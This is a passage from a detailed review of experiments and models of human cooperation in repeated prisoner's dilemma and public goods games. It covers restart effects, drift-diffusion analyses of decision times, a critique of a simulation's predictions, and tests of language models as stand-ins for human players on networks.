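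Sabin and colleagues also found that repayment declined faster after each restart. Selection may explain part of this. The 197 groups that received five loans had to repay each of the first four well enough to qualify for the next, so their early loans would show better repayment than their fifth even if their behaviour had not changed.

### Four hundred games in a month

A single restart cannot show whether cooperation still jumps after people have been through many restarts. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 113 people on Mechanical Turk to play on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Each day they played 20 two-player games of ten rounds, with no network and a random new partner for each game.

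Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points per round, mutual defection 3, defecting on a cooperator 7 and cooperating with a defector 1. This is a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2 in which both players also receive 3 points. Players knew that each game had ten rounds. They played anonymously in two pools of 56 and 57 people, so over 400 games each person would meet everyone else in their pool about seven times without recognising them. Ninety-four people completed at least 18 of the 20 days and earned $107 on average. The 19 who dropped out had cooperated about as much as the rest.

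More than 80% of players cooperated in the first round on the first day, compared with 40% to 60% in most earlier experiments. Cooperation stayed high for most of each game, dropped in the last rounds, and jumped back when the next game began. This jump is easier to explain than the one Andreoni found, because players had a new partner and another ten rounds to play, so they again had something to gain from cooperating.

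During the first week, players began to defect earlier in the game. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell each day, as it would if each player tried to defect just before their partner did. After about day 7, the distribution of the round of first defection no longer changed significantly from day to day. Over the whole month, players cooperated in more than 84% of their choices, and in 15% to 20% of games nobody defected.

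Cooperation also partly recovered overnight. In rounds 9 and 10, it was 17 and 14 points higher, respectively, in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before. The pool of partners and the rules were the same, so the break itself probably made people more willing to cooperate. This is some of the best evidence for a fresh-start effect that does not depend on influencing a particular partner.

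Mao and colleagues worked out each player's strategy from their choices. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, 36 of the 94 players (38%) cooperated until their partner defected. Mao and colleagues call these players resilient cooperators. From the second day on, they earned significantly less than the others, who mostly planned to defect first somewhere between rounds 7 and 10. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had resisted the temptation to defect first, and 33 of them were resilient cooperators. Some gave other people's welfare as their reason, some gave fairness, and others thought cooperating paid in the long run.

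### How a minority can stop the decline

To find out whether cooperation had stopped falling, Mao and colleagues simulated 100 players. Some were resilient cooperators. The others counted when their past partners had defected, estimated how much each plan would earn, and usually chose one of the best. With no resilient cooperators, defection spread back from round 10 to round 1 over 400 games. When 40% of the players were resilient, defection settled within 100 to 150 games, most often in round 9, and cooperation stayed stable for 4,000 games.

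To see why, suppose that all the players who are not resilient plan to defect for the first time in the same round. The table gives a player's total payoff over ten rounds if they defect one round before the others or wait until round 10.

| Round in which the others first defect | Defect one round earlier | Wait until round 10, no resilient cooperators | Wait until round 10, 40% resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
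| 10 | 50 | 48 | 49.6 |
| 9 | 48 | 44 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 46 | 42 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 44 | 40 | 44.8 |

Without resilient cooperators, defecting one round earlier always earns more than waiting, so defection keeps moving earlier. If 40% of players are resilient, defecting earlier no longer earns more when the others defect in round 8. Once the others defect in round 7, waiting until the end earns more, because the long run of mutual cooperation with a resilient partner makes up for being exploited by the rest. After the first week of the experiment, non-resilient players first defected in round 8.2 on average.

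The same payoffs determine the smallest share of resilient cooperators that can prevent a complete collapse. If all the other non-resilient players defect from the start, a player who waits until round 10 to defect scores 2 points less against one of them (28 instead of 30) but 18 more against a resilient cooperator (52 instead of 34). Waiting therefore gives a higher average score if more than one partner in ten is resilient. In the simulations, cooperation also collapsed completely when the share was below about 10%.

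However, the simulated resilient cooperators never give up, while some of the real players did. At first, more than 40% of players cooperated until betrayed, and one who later stopped complained of "being cheated over and over again in the final rounds". The 36 kept cooperating for the rest of the month, but the experiment cannot show how many would have continued for a year. The simulation also did not reproduce the overnight recovery.

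### Two years of online games

Some people on Mechanical Turk had even more varied experience. *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, by Mason, Suri and Watts, combines 571 online games that 466 people played over two years, including the public goods game of Suri and Watts and the partner-choice experiment of Wang, Suri and Watts. Most people played the public goods game once, but a few played it more than 100 times.

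In the public goods game, the estimated chance that a player contributed more than half of their points in the first round fell from about 60% to about 30% over 110 games. Experienced players also cut their contributions faster within a game. Mason and colleagues estimate that cooperation would take more than 200 games to disappear. Suri and Watts had not seen this decline in their 73 network games, probably because it was so slow.

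In the partner-choice game, a 12-round multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, experience raised cooperation in the early rounds, but its later effect depended on the payoffs. When cooperators lost only 1 point for each defecting neighbour, experienced players began to defect earlier, around round 5. When they lost 5 points, experienced players kept cooperating until about round 10. The second result comes from only ten games with 53 people, some of whom had already played the first version.

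In the third game, players searched for hidden oil fields. Exploring new ground helped the group, while copying a neighbour's find helped the player who copied. Experienced players explored more at first and copied more near the end, but the changes were small, and players may not have recognised the game as a dilemma.

In all three games, people chose how often to play, and the experimenters had not designed the studies to test learning. Mason and colleagues therefore checked whether people who went on to play many games had been different from the start, and found no sign that they had. Their results are still weaker evidence than those of Mao and colleagues, whose players all had nearly the same amount of practice.

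### From pairs to networks

Resilient cooperators may be much less effective on a network. In a pair, a player has a 40% chance of meeting one. If the same share held on a lattice, all of a player's neighbours would be resilient only 2.6% of the time with four neighbours and 0.07% of the time with eight. A resilient cooperator on a lattice also cannot stop cooperating with one defector without hurting the other neighbours.

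The decline that Mao and colleagues studied also differs from the one on networks. Their players knew when each game would end, and cooperation within a game fell mainly in the last rounds. In the Madrid and Aragon experiments, players did not know when the game would end, and cooperation fell from the first rounds. A minority that keeps defection from spreading to earlier rounds when the end is known would not necessarily prevent that early fall.

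The public goods games of Suri and Watts come closer to reshuffling between games on a network. Panel members kept the same neighbours for ten rounds and then played another game with new ones. But no group kept its neighbours from one game to the next, so the data cannot show whether new neighbours helped. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also reshuffled groups between games without keeping any together for comparison.

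New neighbours could even lower cooperation. Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, analysed about 1.5 million contributions by some 135,000 online players. Cooperation was lower where group membership changed more, and newcomers contributed less than established members until they had settled in. Reshuffling between games makes every player a newcomer at once, but nobody has to fit in with an established group, so the effect may be smaller.

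Simulations based on people's decision times predict more cooperation when players are reshuffled between games, but the restart effect alone would add little unless cooperation jumps sharply at each restart. With the invented responses under which cooperation settles at 23%, it would average 29% if each new game of ten rounds began at 55%. If each game began at 32%, as cooperation did when fixed neighbours returned in Madrid, the average would be less than 25%. The gain could be larger because real players take longer to settle than this calculation assumes, but it would shrink if the jumps became smaller with experience.

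## Predicting choices from decision times, 2018 to 2024

The computers in Madrid recorded how long each of the 169 players took over each choice. Gallotti and Grujić used these times to study whether people cooperated on impulse or after thinking it over. In 2024 a group that included Gallotti turned the analysis into a simulation of conditions that nobody had tried with people. In one, simulated players who got new neighbours every 30 rounds ended up cooperating about 35% of the time instead of 20%. Almost all of this gain comes from a counter that the simulation resets to zero whenever the neighbours change. This prediction follows from how the model is built, and no experiment has confirmed it.

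### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for quick choices between two options, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. It treats a choice as a running tally of evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence for cooperating raises the tally and evidence for defecting lowers it, with a good deal of random noise. The player cooperates if the tally reaches an upper boundary and defects if it reaches zero.

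Four quantities describe the process. The boundary, a, is the height the tally must reach, so a cautious player has a high boundary and takes longer to decide. The start point, z, is the fraction of that height at which the tally begins, and a value above 0.5 means the player leans towards cooperating. The drift, v, is the tally's average movement per second, and a negative drift moves it towards defection. The non-decision time covers everything else, such as noticing that a new round has begun and clicking the mouse.

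If the tally starts midway, the chance of cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^(−av))

With a boundary of a = 5, a start point of 0.5 and no drift, the chance of cooperating is 50% and the choice takes a²/4, or 6.25 seconds, on average. A drift of −0.2 lowers the chance to 27%. A start point of 0.27 with no drift would also give 27%, because without drift the chance of cooperating equals the start point.

Researchers need decision times to distinguish these two cases, because both can produce the same choices. A player whose tally starts near zero defects quickly and cooperates slowly, since the tally has further to climb before the player cooperates. If the tally starts midway, cooperating and defecting take equally long on average, however strong the drift.

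### Impulse and deliberation in Madrid

Gallotti and Grujić estimated the four quantities for each round from the players' choices and decision times, excluding choices the computer made. They pooled the 169 players and treated each as the same average person. The table gives their estimates for each phase as a whole. The last row is their measure of deliberation, calculated from the figures above it.

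| | Fixed neighbours, first phase | Reshuffled every round | Fixed neighbours, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average decision time | 6.7 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Cooperation rate | 28.7% | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| Boundary | 5.32 | 4.86 | 4.73 |
| Drift | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Start point | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Non-decision time | 0.38 seconds | 0.34 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
| Rationality ratio | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

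They interpret the start point as intuition and the drift as deliberation. Their "rationality ratio" measures how much of the departure from random choice comes from the drift. In the first phase, the boundary and drift alone would give a cooperation rate of 25.4%, which is 24.6 points below 50%. The actual rate was 3.3 points higher, which they attribute to intuition. The ratio is 24.6 divided by the sum of the two effects, 27.9, or 0.88.

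The ratio began near 0.5 and settled above 0.8 after about 20 rounds. The drift was close to zero in the first round, as expected when players know nothing yet about their neighbours, so the first choices may have been entirely intuitive. The ratio also rose in the fixed pairs that Gallotti and Grujić analysed for comparison, but there the drift was towards cooperation. Deliberation in their sense can therefore favour either action, depending on what the players have learned from the game.

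The start point fell during each phase in Madrid and returned to about 0.55 at the beginning of the next. Gallotti and Grujić interpret this as a natural optimism about other people that survives bad experiences. The recovery had little effect on what the players did, however, since only 32% of them cooperated in the first round of the last phase. With a start point of 0.55 and a boundary of 5, that rate requires a drift of about −0.19, nearly as strong as the average over the whole first phase. If the start point did recover, the players' drift toward defection carried over from earlier phases.

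It is also doubtful whether the drift measures deliberation. Someone who has decided to defect in every round has a strong negative drift but needs very little thought. More players in Madrid always defected under reshuffling than in the first phase. Pooling them with everyone else makes the average drift more negative and the ratio higher, even if nobody deliberates more. Gallotti and Grujić instead attribute the stronger drift under reshuffling to an easier task, since players had no particular neighbours to keep track of. Both explanations may be true, and a fit to pooled data cannot separate the two effects.

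Montero-Porras, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments*, avoided the pooling by estimating the quantities for each player. They used the Madrid data, as well as data from an experiment with pairs and from the groups of 16 that Grujić and Lenaerts had studied. They also scored each player's generosity with the "relative allocation", an angle whose tangent is what the player's choices brought to others divided by what they brought to the player. The score is 0° for a player who only takes, 45° for one who shares equally, and close to 90° for one who mostly gives.

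The drift was strongest at the two ends of this scale, among people who nearly always defected or nearly always cooperated. People near 45°, who tended to respond to what others did, had a drift near zero. A strong drift therefore seems to be associated with settled habits at least as much as with careful thought.

The start point does not fit its label any better. In the Madrid data, less generous players tended to have start points slightly closer to cooperation (the correlation between generosity and start point was −0.24 in the phase with fixed neighbours). If the start point measured an impulse to cooperate, the least generous players would have tended to have the strongest impulse. The only significant positive correlation was in the pairs whose partners changed.

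### Predicting the next round from the last

These analyses describe rounds that have already happened. Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting human cooperation*, set out to predict each round from the ones before. They made each of the four quantities a weighted sum of things known after the previous round, and estimated the weights from the first fixed phase in Madrid. Then they used the same weights on the last fixed phase. Their equation for the drift is

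drift = 0.137A − 0.136t − 0.087

Here A is the player's relative allocation in the last round alone, rescaled to run from −1 at 0° to 1 at 90°, and t is the number of rounds the player has spent with the current neighbours, divided by 47, the length of the first phase.

The boundary is lower when more rounds have been played in total, when more neighbours cooperated, and when the player has just cooperated. It is higher when the player's last choice was slow. The start point depends on how the gains were divided over the last five rounds, but the weights are so small that it stays between about 0.51 and 0.60.

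Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues judged the predictions by R², which is 1 if the predicted distribution of decision times matches the real one perfectly. It was 0.79 in round 3 of the last phase, 0.90 in round 37 and 0.98 in round 51, and above 0.75 in every round. Estimates fitted to each round afterwards did about equally well. The model also reproduced the distribution of players' total earnings, without the player types that Grujić and colleagues had used.

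This is a good result for a simple model, but the test was easier than it sounds. The 169 people in the last phase were the same people whose earlier choices had been used to set the weights. Each prediction also started from every player's actual choice in the previous round, so errors could not build up. Once cooperation has settled, it changes little between rounds, so a forecast of no change would probably have done well too. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues did not report one for comparison.

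They also averaged the predicted quantities over all players before comparing them with the data. A model could therefore pass this test while getting individual players wrong, if the errors cancelled out. Such an average can hide, for example, how players respond to their neighbours.

### More cooperation among defectors

To test how neighbours affect a player in the model, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues simulated one player with seven programmed neighbours. The neighbours cooperated with a fixed probability regardless of what the player did, and this probability ranged from 0 to 1 across runs. The player's cooperation fell over 58 rounds at every probability, though it was slightly higher when the neighbours cooperated less.

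In Madrid, by contrast, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In Suri and Watts's experiment, seed players who contributed raised the contributions of the people around them.

The published weights are enough to find the source of the difference. The table shows the results of applying them to a player halfway through the first phase whose tally starts midway and whose last choice took a tenth of the longest time in the training data. It also gives the probabilities from the straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used for the players in Madrid.

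| Neighbours who cooperated, out of seven | After cooperating: model | After cooperating: people in Madrid | After defecting: model | After defecting: people in Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 56% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 39% | 73% | 21% | 9% |
| 6 | 36% | 91% | 21% | 6% |

The model reproduces the gap between players who have just cooperated and players who have just defected. Among players who have just cooperated, however, it reverses the effect of the neighbours, predicting less cooperation when more neighbours cooperate. The reversal remains when the tally begins at the fitted start points instead of midway. For a player who has cooperated for five rounds in the same surroundings, the fitted start points raise the predicted chance of cooperating to 51% with two cooperating neighbours and 42% with six. The reversal also holds at the beginning and the end of the phase.

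Over many rounds, the differences in the model nearly cancel out. A player who always has two cooperating neighbours settles at a cooperation rate of about 26%, and one who always has six settles at about 25%. The lines for the real players imply rates of 22% and 42%.

The cause is the relative allocation. When a player cooperates and two of the seven neighbours do too, the model's allocation is 21 units for the player and 71 for the others, an angle of 74°. When six neighbours cooperate, the figures are 49 and 59, and the angle is only 50°. The formula therefore rates a cooperator among defectors as the most generous, although that player is the most exploited. After a defection, the others gain nothing from the player and the angle is always 0°, so the drift does not depend on what the neighbours do.

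The weight on this score is positive, probably because players who have just cooperated are far more likely to cooperate next than players who have just defected. The cooperators score between 45° and 85°, and the defectors score 0°. But the same weight also applies among the cooperators, where a higher score only means that more neighbours defected. Montero-Porras and colleagues had used the angle to describe a person over a whole game, whereas over a single round it mostly reflects what the neighbours did.

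Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues explain the result differently. They point out that, by their payoff formula, cooperating pays slightly better than defecting when very few neighbours cooperate. But the formula counts a cooperating player as one of their own cooperating neighbours, so a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns 7(m + 1) and a defector earns 10m. With two cooperating neighbours, cooperating earns 21 and defecting earns 20. In the Madrid experiment, players had eight neighbours and did not play against themselves, so in the same situation cooperating paid 14 cents and defecting paid 20. With no cooperating neighbours, the formula gives 7 for cooperating, but players in Madrid earned nothing either way.

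No participant in Madrid ever earned more in a round by cooperating, so the explanation cannot apply to them. Correcting the formula would not fix the model, because a cooperator's angle would still fall from 90° with no cooperating neighbours to 45° with all eight cooperating.

### New neighbours every 30 rounds

The simulation of reshuffling again placed one player with seven programmed neighbours, this time for 90 rounds. In one version the neighbours stayed the same. In the other, the player got a new group after rounds 30 and 60. The groups cooperated 80%, 20% and 80% of the time, or 20%, 80% and 20%. Cooperation jumped with each new group and then declined, ending near 35%, compared with about 20% for the player who kept the same neighbours. The order of the groups made no significant difference.

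Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues note that this agrees with the restart effect, which experiments with people have repeatedly found. The agreement follows from how they set up the equations. The variable t, which pulls the drift towards defection, counts only the rounds with the current neighbours, so a new group resets it to zero and removes the pull. A separate counter for the total number of rounds played never resets, but it affects only the boundary.

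The first phase in Madrid could not show whether the drift depends on total experience or on time with the current neighbours, because players kept the same neighbours throughout and the two counters were always equal. If players defect more over time because they come to understand the game, the drift should depend on total experience, and new neighbours would make little difference. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues assumed that the drift depends on time with the current neighbours.

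The weights give a rough estimate of how much the counter matters. If 80% of the neighbours cooperate and the player's total experience is held fixed, cooperation settles at about 21% with the counter at 90 rounds and about 34% with the counter at 30. Resetting the counter is therefore enough to produce nearly the whole gain.

The comparison also extrapolates beyond the model's data. In the model, the pull towards defection grows linearly with every round counted, and 90 rounds is almost twice the length of the phase used to estimate the weights. Observed cooperation in that phase levelled off after about 25 rounds. If the counter stopped at 47, cooperation by the player with unchanged neighbours would settle near 30%, and new neighbours would add only about four percentage points.

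There is some evidence for resetting at least part of the counter. Cooperation in Madrid jumped when the players got new fixed neighbours for the last phase, and the model predicted the rest of that phase well. But this was a single reset, and it followed 60 rounds of reshuffling that the model leaves out of the players' total experience, so it cannot show what changing neighbours every 30 rounds would do. The simulation also left out neighbours' reactions. On a real network, everyone would get new neighbours at once, and each player's first few choices would affect the others' later choices.

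### Rewards, penalties and time pressure

Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues also changed the payoffs in simulated groups of eight. In some runs they added 1 to 4 units to both payoffs for cooperating, and in others they subtracted the same amount from both payoffs for defecting. Either change raised cooperation, the penalty slightly more.

All the choices behind the weights came from a game with one set of payoffs, so the model had no data on how people react to other payoffs. Changing the payoffs affects its predictions mainly through the relative allocation, with odd results. For a defector with two cooperating neighbours and a penalty of 4 units, the published formulas give a gain of −12 for the player and −24 for the others. The ratio of the others' gain to the player's is 2, which gives an angle of 63°, so the penalty makes the defector look generous. With the other settings unchanged, that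 player's predicted chance of cooperating next rises from 20% to 38%.

A reward of 4 units makes a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours less likely to cooperate again, at 37% instead of 43%, because the player's own gains grow faster than the others' and the angle shrinks. Defectors become more likely to cooperate because the formula credits them with the rewards their neighbours receive. These simulations are not evidence that rewards and penalties help real groups, though they may well do so.

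The simulations of time pressure gave players 3, 4 or 5 seconds to choose. If the tally had not reached a boundary by then, the player took the action whose boundary was closer. Cooperation rose by up to almost 10 percentage points. This again follows from the model's structure, because the tally starts slightly above the middle and drifts down, so more players still lean towards cooperating if it stops early. With a boundary of 4, a start point of 0.55 and a drift of −0.25, a player cooperates 31% of the time without a limit and about 38% with a limit of 3 seconds.

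Researchers disagree about whether people do the same. An influential set of experiments found that people contribute more to public goods when they must decide quickly. Gallotti and Grujić note that a later replication of 21 independent experiments did not confirm this. They also cite a meta-analysis in which deliberation reduced cooperation that brings the player no benefit, but not cooperation that may benefit the player later. Cooperating can bring later benefits in a game of many rounds with the same neighbours, so it is not clear that a time limit would increase cooperation there.

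### The 2025 version and the claims about people

A later version has the same title, *Predicting human cooperation* (Alvarez Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract describes the same three kinds of simulation, mentions no new experiment, and reports that the model's behavior is consistent with established findings about people.

The Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in Trento, the research institute where the team works, presented the results to the public that October in *What a Brain-Simulating Model Revealed About the Hidden Rules of Human Cooperation* (2025). The article describes them as insights into human behaviour, including that we cooperate more when we expect less cooperation from others. This is the reversed response in the table above. The article explains it by claiming that cooperating among defectors is advantageous, but the players in Madrid had no such advantage.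 In the same article, Ferrarotti describes the jump after a change of neighbours as "reflecting a reset of trust", although the model contains no measure of trust, only the counter.

Other researchers have continued to use decision times to study cooperation among people. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* reports that, in public goods games on networks, how long people take to choose helps predict whether they cooperate later and how they respond when they can change their links. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* fits a drift-diffusion model to each participant separately, in prisoner's dilemmas where people may or may not know their partner's choice. Neither study tests the effect of giving players new neighbours every 30 rounds. The rise from 20% to 35% has been shown only for one simulated player among programmed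 neighbours, and the size of any such gain among people is unknown.

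## Language models in the same networks

Simulated players do only what their designers' equations make them do. For example, the predicted jump in cooperation came from a counter built into the players. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from enormous amounts of text written by people. A researcher can give one the instructions from an experiment and ask it to choose. Several teams have now run networks in which every player is a language model. One model came fairly close to people's average cooperation rates, but the models did not respond to their neighbours, or to losing them, as people do.

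### Stand-ins for people

Even the large experiment in Aragon produced only one group of players per network. Language models play without payment, as Gao and Raffo (2026) point out in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, so researchers could run hundreds of groups, including arrangements that nobody has tried with people. The results would tell us about people only if the models behaved like them, so researchers usually begin by repeating an experiment whose human results they already know. Games suit this purpose, according to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), because they have rules that are easy to put into words and plenty of data on how people play.

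Language model agents are also worth studying for their own sake. AI systems increasingly act without supervision and interact with one another, which is why *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) examines how groups of them cooperate. Even when a model is a poor stand-in for a person, experiments can show how it plays against copies of itself.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a ring

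Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Eight copies of a model played the longer laboratory game, on a fixed ring or reshuffled every round. For the 15-round online game, 25 copies played each of the nine combinations of benefit and number of neighbours. Han and colleagues ran each condition five times and show most cooperation rates only in graphs.

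In the laboratory game, people cooperated more on the fixed ring than when they were reshuffled, whereas GPT-4 agents cooperated more when reshuffled. GPT-3.5 agents did not sustain cooperation on the fixed ring, and they fell into a cycle that repeated every two rounds, a pattern not seen in people.

In the 15-round game, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50% of the time, regardless of the benefit and the number of neighbours. People ended at 53% when b/c was above k and at 36% otherwise, so GPT-3.5 matched them when b/c was above k only because it stayed near 50% in every condition. GPT-4's cooperation varied more. It was high with two neighbours, especially when b/c was above k, and much lower when there were more neighbours and b/c was no higher than k. The paper's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4, which kept up cooperation on some fixed rings, although keeping the same neighbours did not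 increase its cooperation.

The agents' earnings also differed from people's. When b/c was above k, clustering let people who cooperated earn back most of what they lost by doing so. But among the agents, defectors earned significantly more than cooperators whether or not b/c exceeded k.

Han and colleagues also gave single agents four scripted neighbours for 25 rounds. All four neighbours cooperated for the first five rounds, and then one, two or three of them switched to defection. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude cooperated at high rates at first and almost stopped when only one neighbour still cooperated. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, started near 50%. Based on the lines fitted to the Madrid players, a person with one cooperating neighbour in four would still cooperate about a fifth of the time. GPT-4 and Claude therefore reacted more sharply than those players, although the payoffs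 also differed. The result for Claude is uncertain, because the paper's discussion names GPT-4 and Mistral's model as the ones that adapted.

### Why the fixed ring did not help

Han and colleagues blame the models' training. They think each model gets a rigid "personality" from its training text, often close to tit for tat, and cannot infer what kind of network it is in. This inability is unlikely to be the main reason, because players can benefit from a ring without knowing its shape. Ezaki and Masuda's simulated players knew only their own earnings and still cooperated more on the fixed ring.

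Two tit-for-tat players could fall into a two-round cycle. If one defects once, each then copies the other's last move, and they take turns defecting. But tit-for-tat players respond strongly to each other, and Han and colleagues also describe the agents as less responsive than people, with a cycle "driven by themselves". Both descriptions can hardly be true of the same model.

The prompt, the text the researchers gave the model, may also have contributed. In the preprint of the same title, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) reproduce the opening of one session. They asked the model to pretend to be a human playing a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, so it could draw on what its training text contained about that game. They also told it that the game would last about 15 rounds, which people in the online games did not know.

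Gao and Raffo found a similar reversal in pairs, so the ring probably did not cause it. They had five small open models play 100 rounds with the payoffs from the pairs experiment that Montero-Porras and colleagues analysed. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Llama 3.1 also cooperated more when partners changed.

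In the condition with changing partners, however, the agent had no record of a particular opponent and faced an agent without memory. A player who tends to cooperate until someone defects has little to retaliate against here. The same may be true of GPT-4 in the reshuffled population, whose players Han and colleagues describe as having no memory of past encounters. If so, these experiments changed the agents' memory as well as their partners.

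### Nine models in the seats from Aragon

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put language models in all 625 positions of the Aragon lattice and all 604 positions of the network with hubs. They kept the original payoffs, number of rounds and sequence of random rearrangements in the reshuffled phase. The nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and came from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to change its alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves towards users.

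The agents read much the same instructions as the pupils, including the 20-second limit on each choice. They chose between green and brown, which made them less likely to recognise the game from textbooks. The researchers told them to maximise their own earnings and said that their neighbours were human. From the second round on, each agent saw only the previous round's choices and payoffs, both its own and its neighbours'.

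On the fixed lattice, cooperation differed widely between the nine models. Qwen3 cooperated most, and the modified versions of Llama behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the pupils' average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for most of the other tests. With so much variation among nine models, one was likely to come close to that average by chance. The other three conditions are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the model.

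The table compares Llama 4 with the pupils. "Spread" is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points. The last column gives the spread expected if every agent cooperated at random in each round, with a probability equal to Llama 4's average cooperation rate.

| Condition | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread | Coin-flippers: spread |
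|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Network with hubs, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 | 6.5 |
| Lattice, reshuffled every round | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Network with hubs, reshuffled every round | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 | 6.3 |

On the fixed networks, the agents' cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, as the pupils' had, and the curves for the two networks were again similar. On average, the agents cooperated 8 to 9 points less than the pupils. This gap is larger than the one between the pupils on the two networks, but the match is still reasonable for a model not trained on the experiment.

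The agents and the pupils differed more clearly in their response to reshuffling. On the lattice, it lowered cooperation in both groups, by 5.3 points for the agents and 7.6 for the pupils. On the network with hubs, it lowered the pupils' cooperation by 8.3 points but raised the agents' by 4.7, so using Llama 4 to predict the effect on pupils there would have given the wrong direction.

The agents were unlikely to react to reshuffling as people do. The published prompts do not mention that neighbours will change, and an agent that sees only the last round cannot notice the change. It also cannot become discouraged over 50 rounds, as the pupils may have done before their reshuffled phase began. Experiments with these prompts therefore could not test whether new neighbours every 30 rounds would revive people's cooperation.

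Chance may also explain part of the difference. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times on each fixed network and found consistent curves, but report no repeats for the reshuffled phases. One run of all four conditions requires about 135,000 calls to the model, one for each choice.

### Agents that hardly differ from one another

Even players who are exactly alike will end up with slightly different cooperation rates, just as identical coins rarely land heads equally often. If each player cooperates with probability p in each of n rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates is

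√(p(1 − p) / n)

If every agent cooperated independently with probability 0.291 in each of 51 rounds, chance alone would give their cooperation rates a standard deviation of 0.064. The 625 agents on the fixed lattice had a standard deviation of 0.069, so almost all the variation between them could be chance. Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves lasting differences between agents with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The same calculation for the pupils leaves about 16 points, so the agents were much more alike than the pupils.

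On the fixed network with hubs, the agents' spread was 14.8 points, close to the pupils' 15.8, but it probably has a different source. All the agents ran on the same model with nearly the same prompt, so lasting differences must come mainly from their positions, including how many neighbours they had and who those neighbours were. The pupils' spread was about the same on both networks, which suggests it came from the pupils themselves. Reshuffling supports this interpretation, since it cut the agents' spread to 8.9 points while the pupils' spread rose to 20.9.

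Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the distributions by ranking the pupils and the agents by how often they cooperated, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps between their cooperation rates. As a benchmark, they simulated players who cooperated at random at the pupils' average rate. Llama 4's agents were further from the pupils than these random players were in three of the four conditions, all except the reshuffled network with hubs.

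On the fixed lattice, the coin-flippers and the simulated players matched the pupils about equally badly. The coin-flippers' average gap was 8.5 points, close to that of the best simulation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues infer from this that independent choices around a common average could largely explain the variation among the pupils. This is hard to accept, because such choices would give a spread of about 7 points and the pupils' spread was 17.

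To make the agents more varied, the researchers told some that they were high-school students, gave others a gender, and in one test set each agent's temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a random value between 0 and 2. None of these changes made much difference. Qwen3, the second-closest model, also produced agents that varied less than people.

### Responses that differ from people's

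Players in Aragon showed moody conditional cooperation, responding to cooperative neighbours mainly when they had just cooperated themselves. Llama 4 agents also tended to cooperate more when more of their neighbours had, but their response was often steeper than people's and nonlinear. On the fixed lattice, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. The agents differed most from people after cooperating. On the lattice, their chance of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points, weighting each level of neighbourhood cooperation equally.

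The published switching rates also allow a rough calculation of how much a player's own last action mattered. On the fixed lattice, agents changed their action in 42.1% of rounds. Once the cooperation rate is steady, about half of these changes, or 21% of all choices, must be from cooperation to defection. Only 29.1% of choices were cooperative, so agents that had just cooperated defected next 72% of the time and cooperated again 28% of the time. The other half of the changes followed defections, which made up 70.9% of choices, so agents that had just defected switched to cooperation 30% of the time. The table applies the calculation to all four conditions.

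| Chance of cooperating next | People, after cooperating | People, after defecting | Llama 4, after cooperating | Llama 4, after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 51% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Network with hubs, fixed | 53% | 32% | 37% | 29% |
| Lattice, reshuffled every round | 53% | 19% | 18% | 26% |
| Network with hubs, reshuffled every round | 52% | 23% | 42% | 33% |

Pupils who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate than pupils who had just defected. On the fixed lattice, the agents' last action made almost no difference. With reshuffling on the lattice, agents were less likely to cooperate if they had just done so. This tendency to alternate explains how their spread could be smaller than that of coin-flippers, since extra cooperation in one round tends to be followed by less in the next.

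The agents therefore reached a similar average in a different way. A change that works through people's responses, such as giving a player different neighbours, could shift the agents' average by a different amount or in a different direction than people's, as reshuffling did.

### Adding random players

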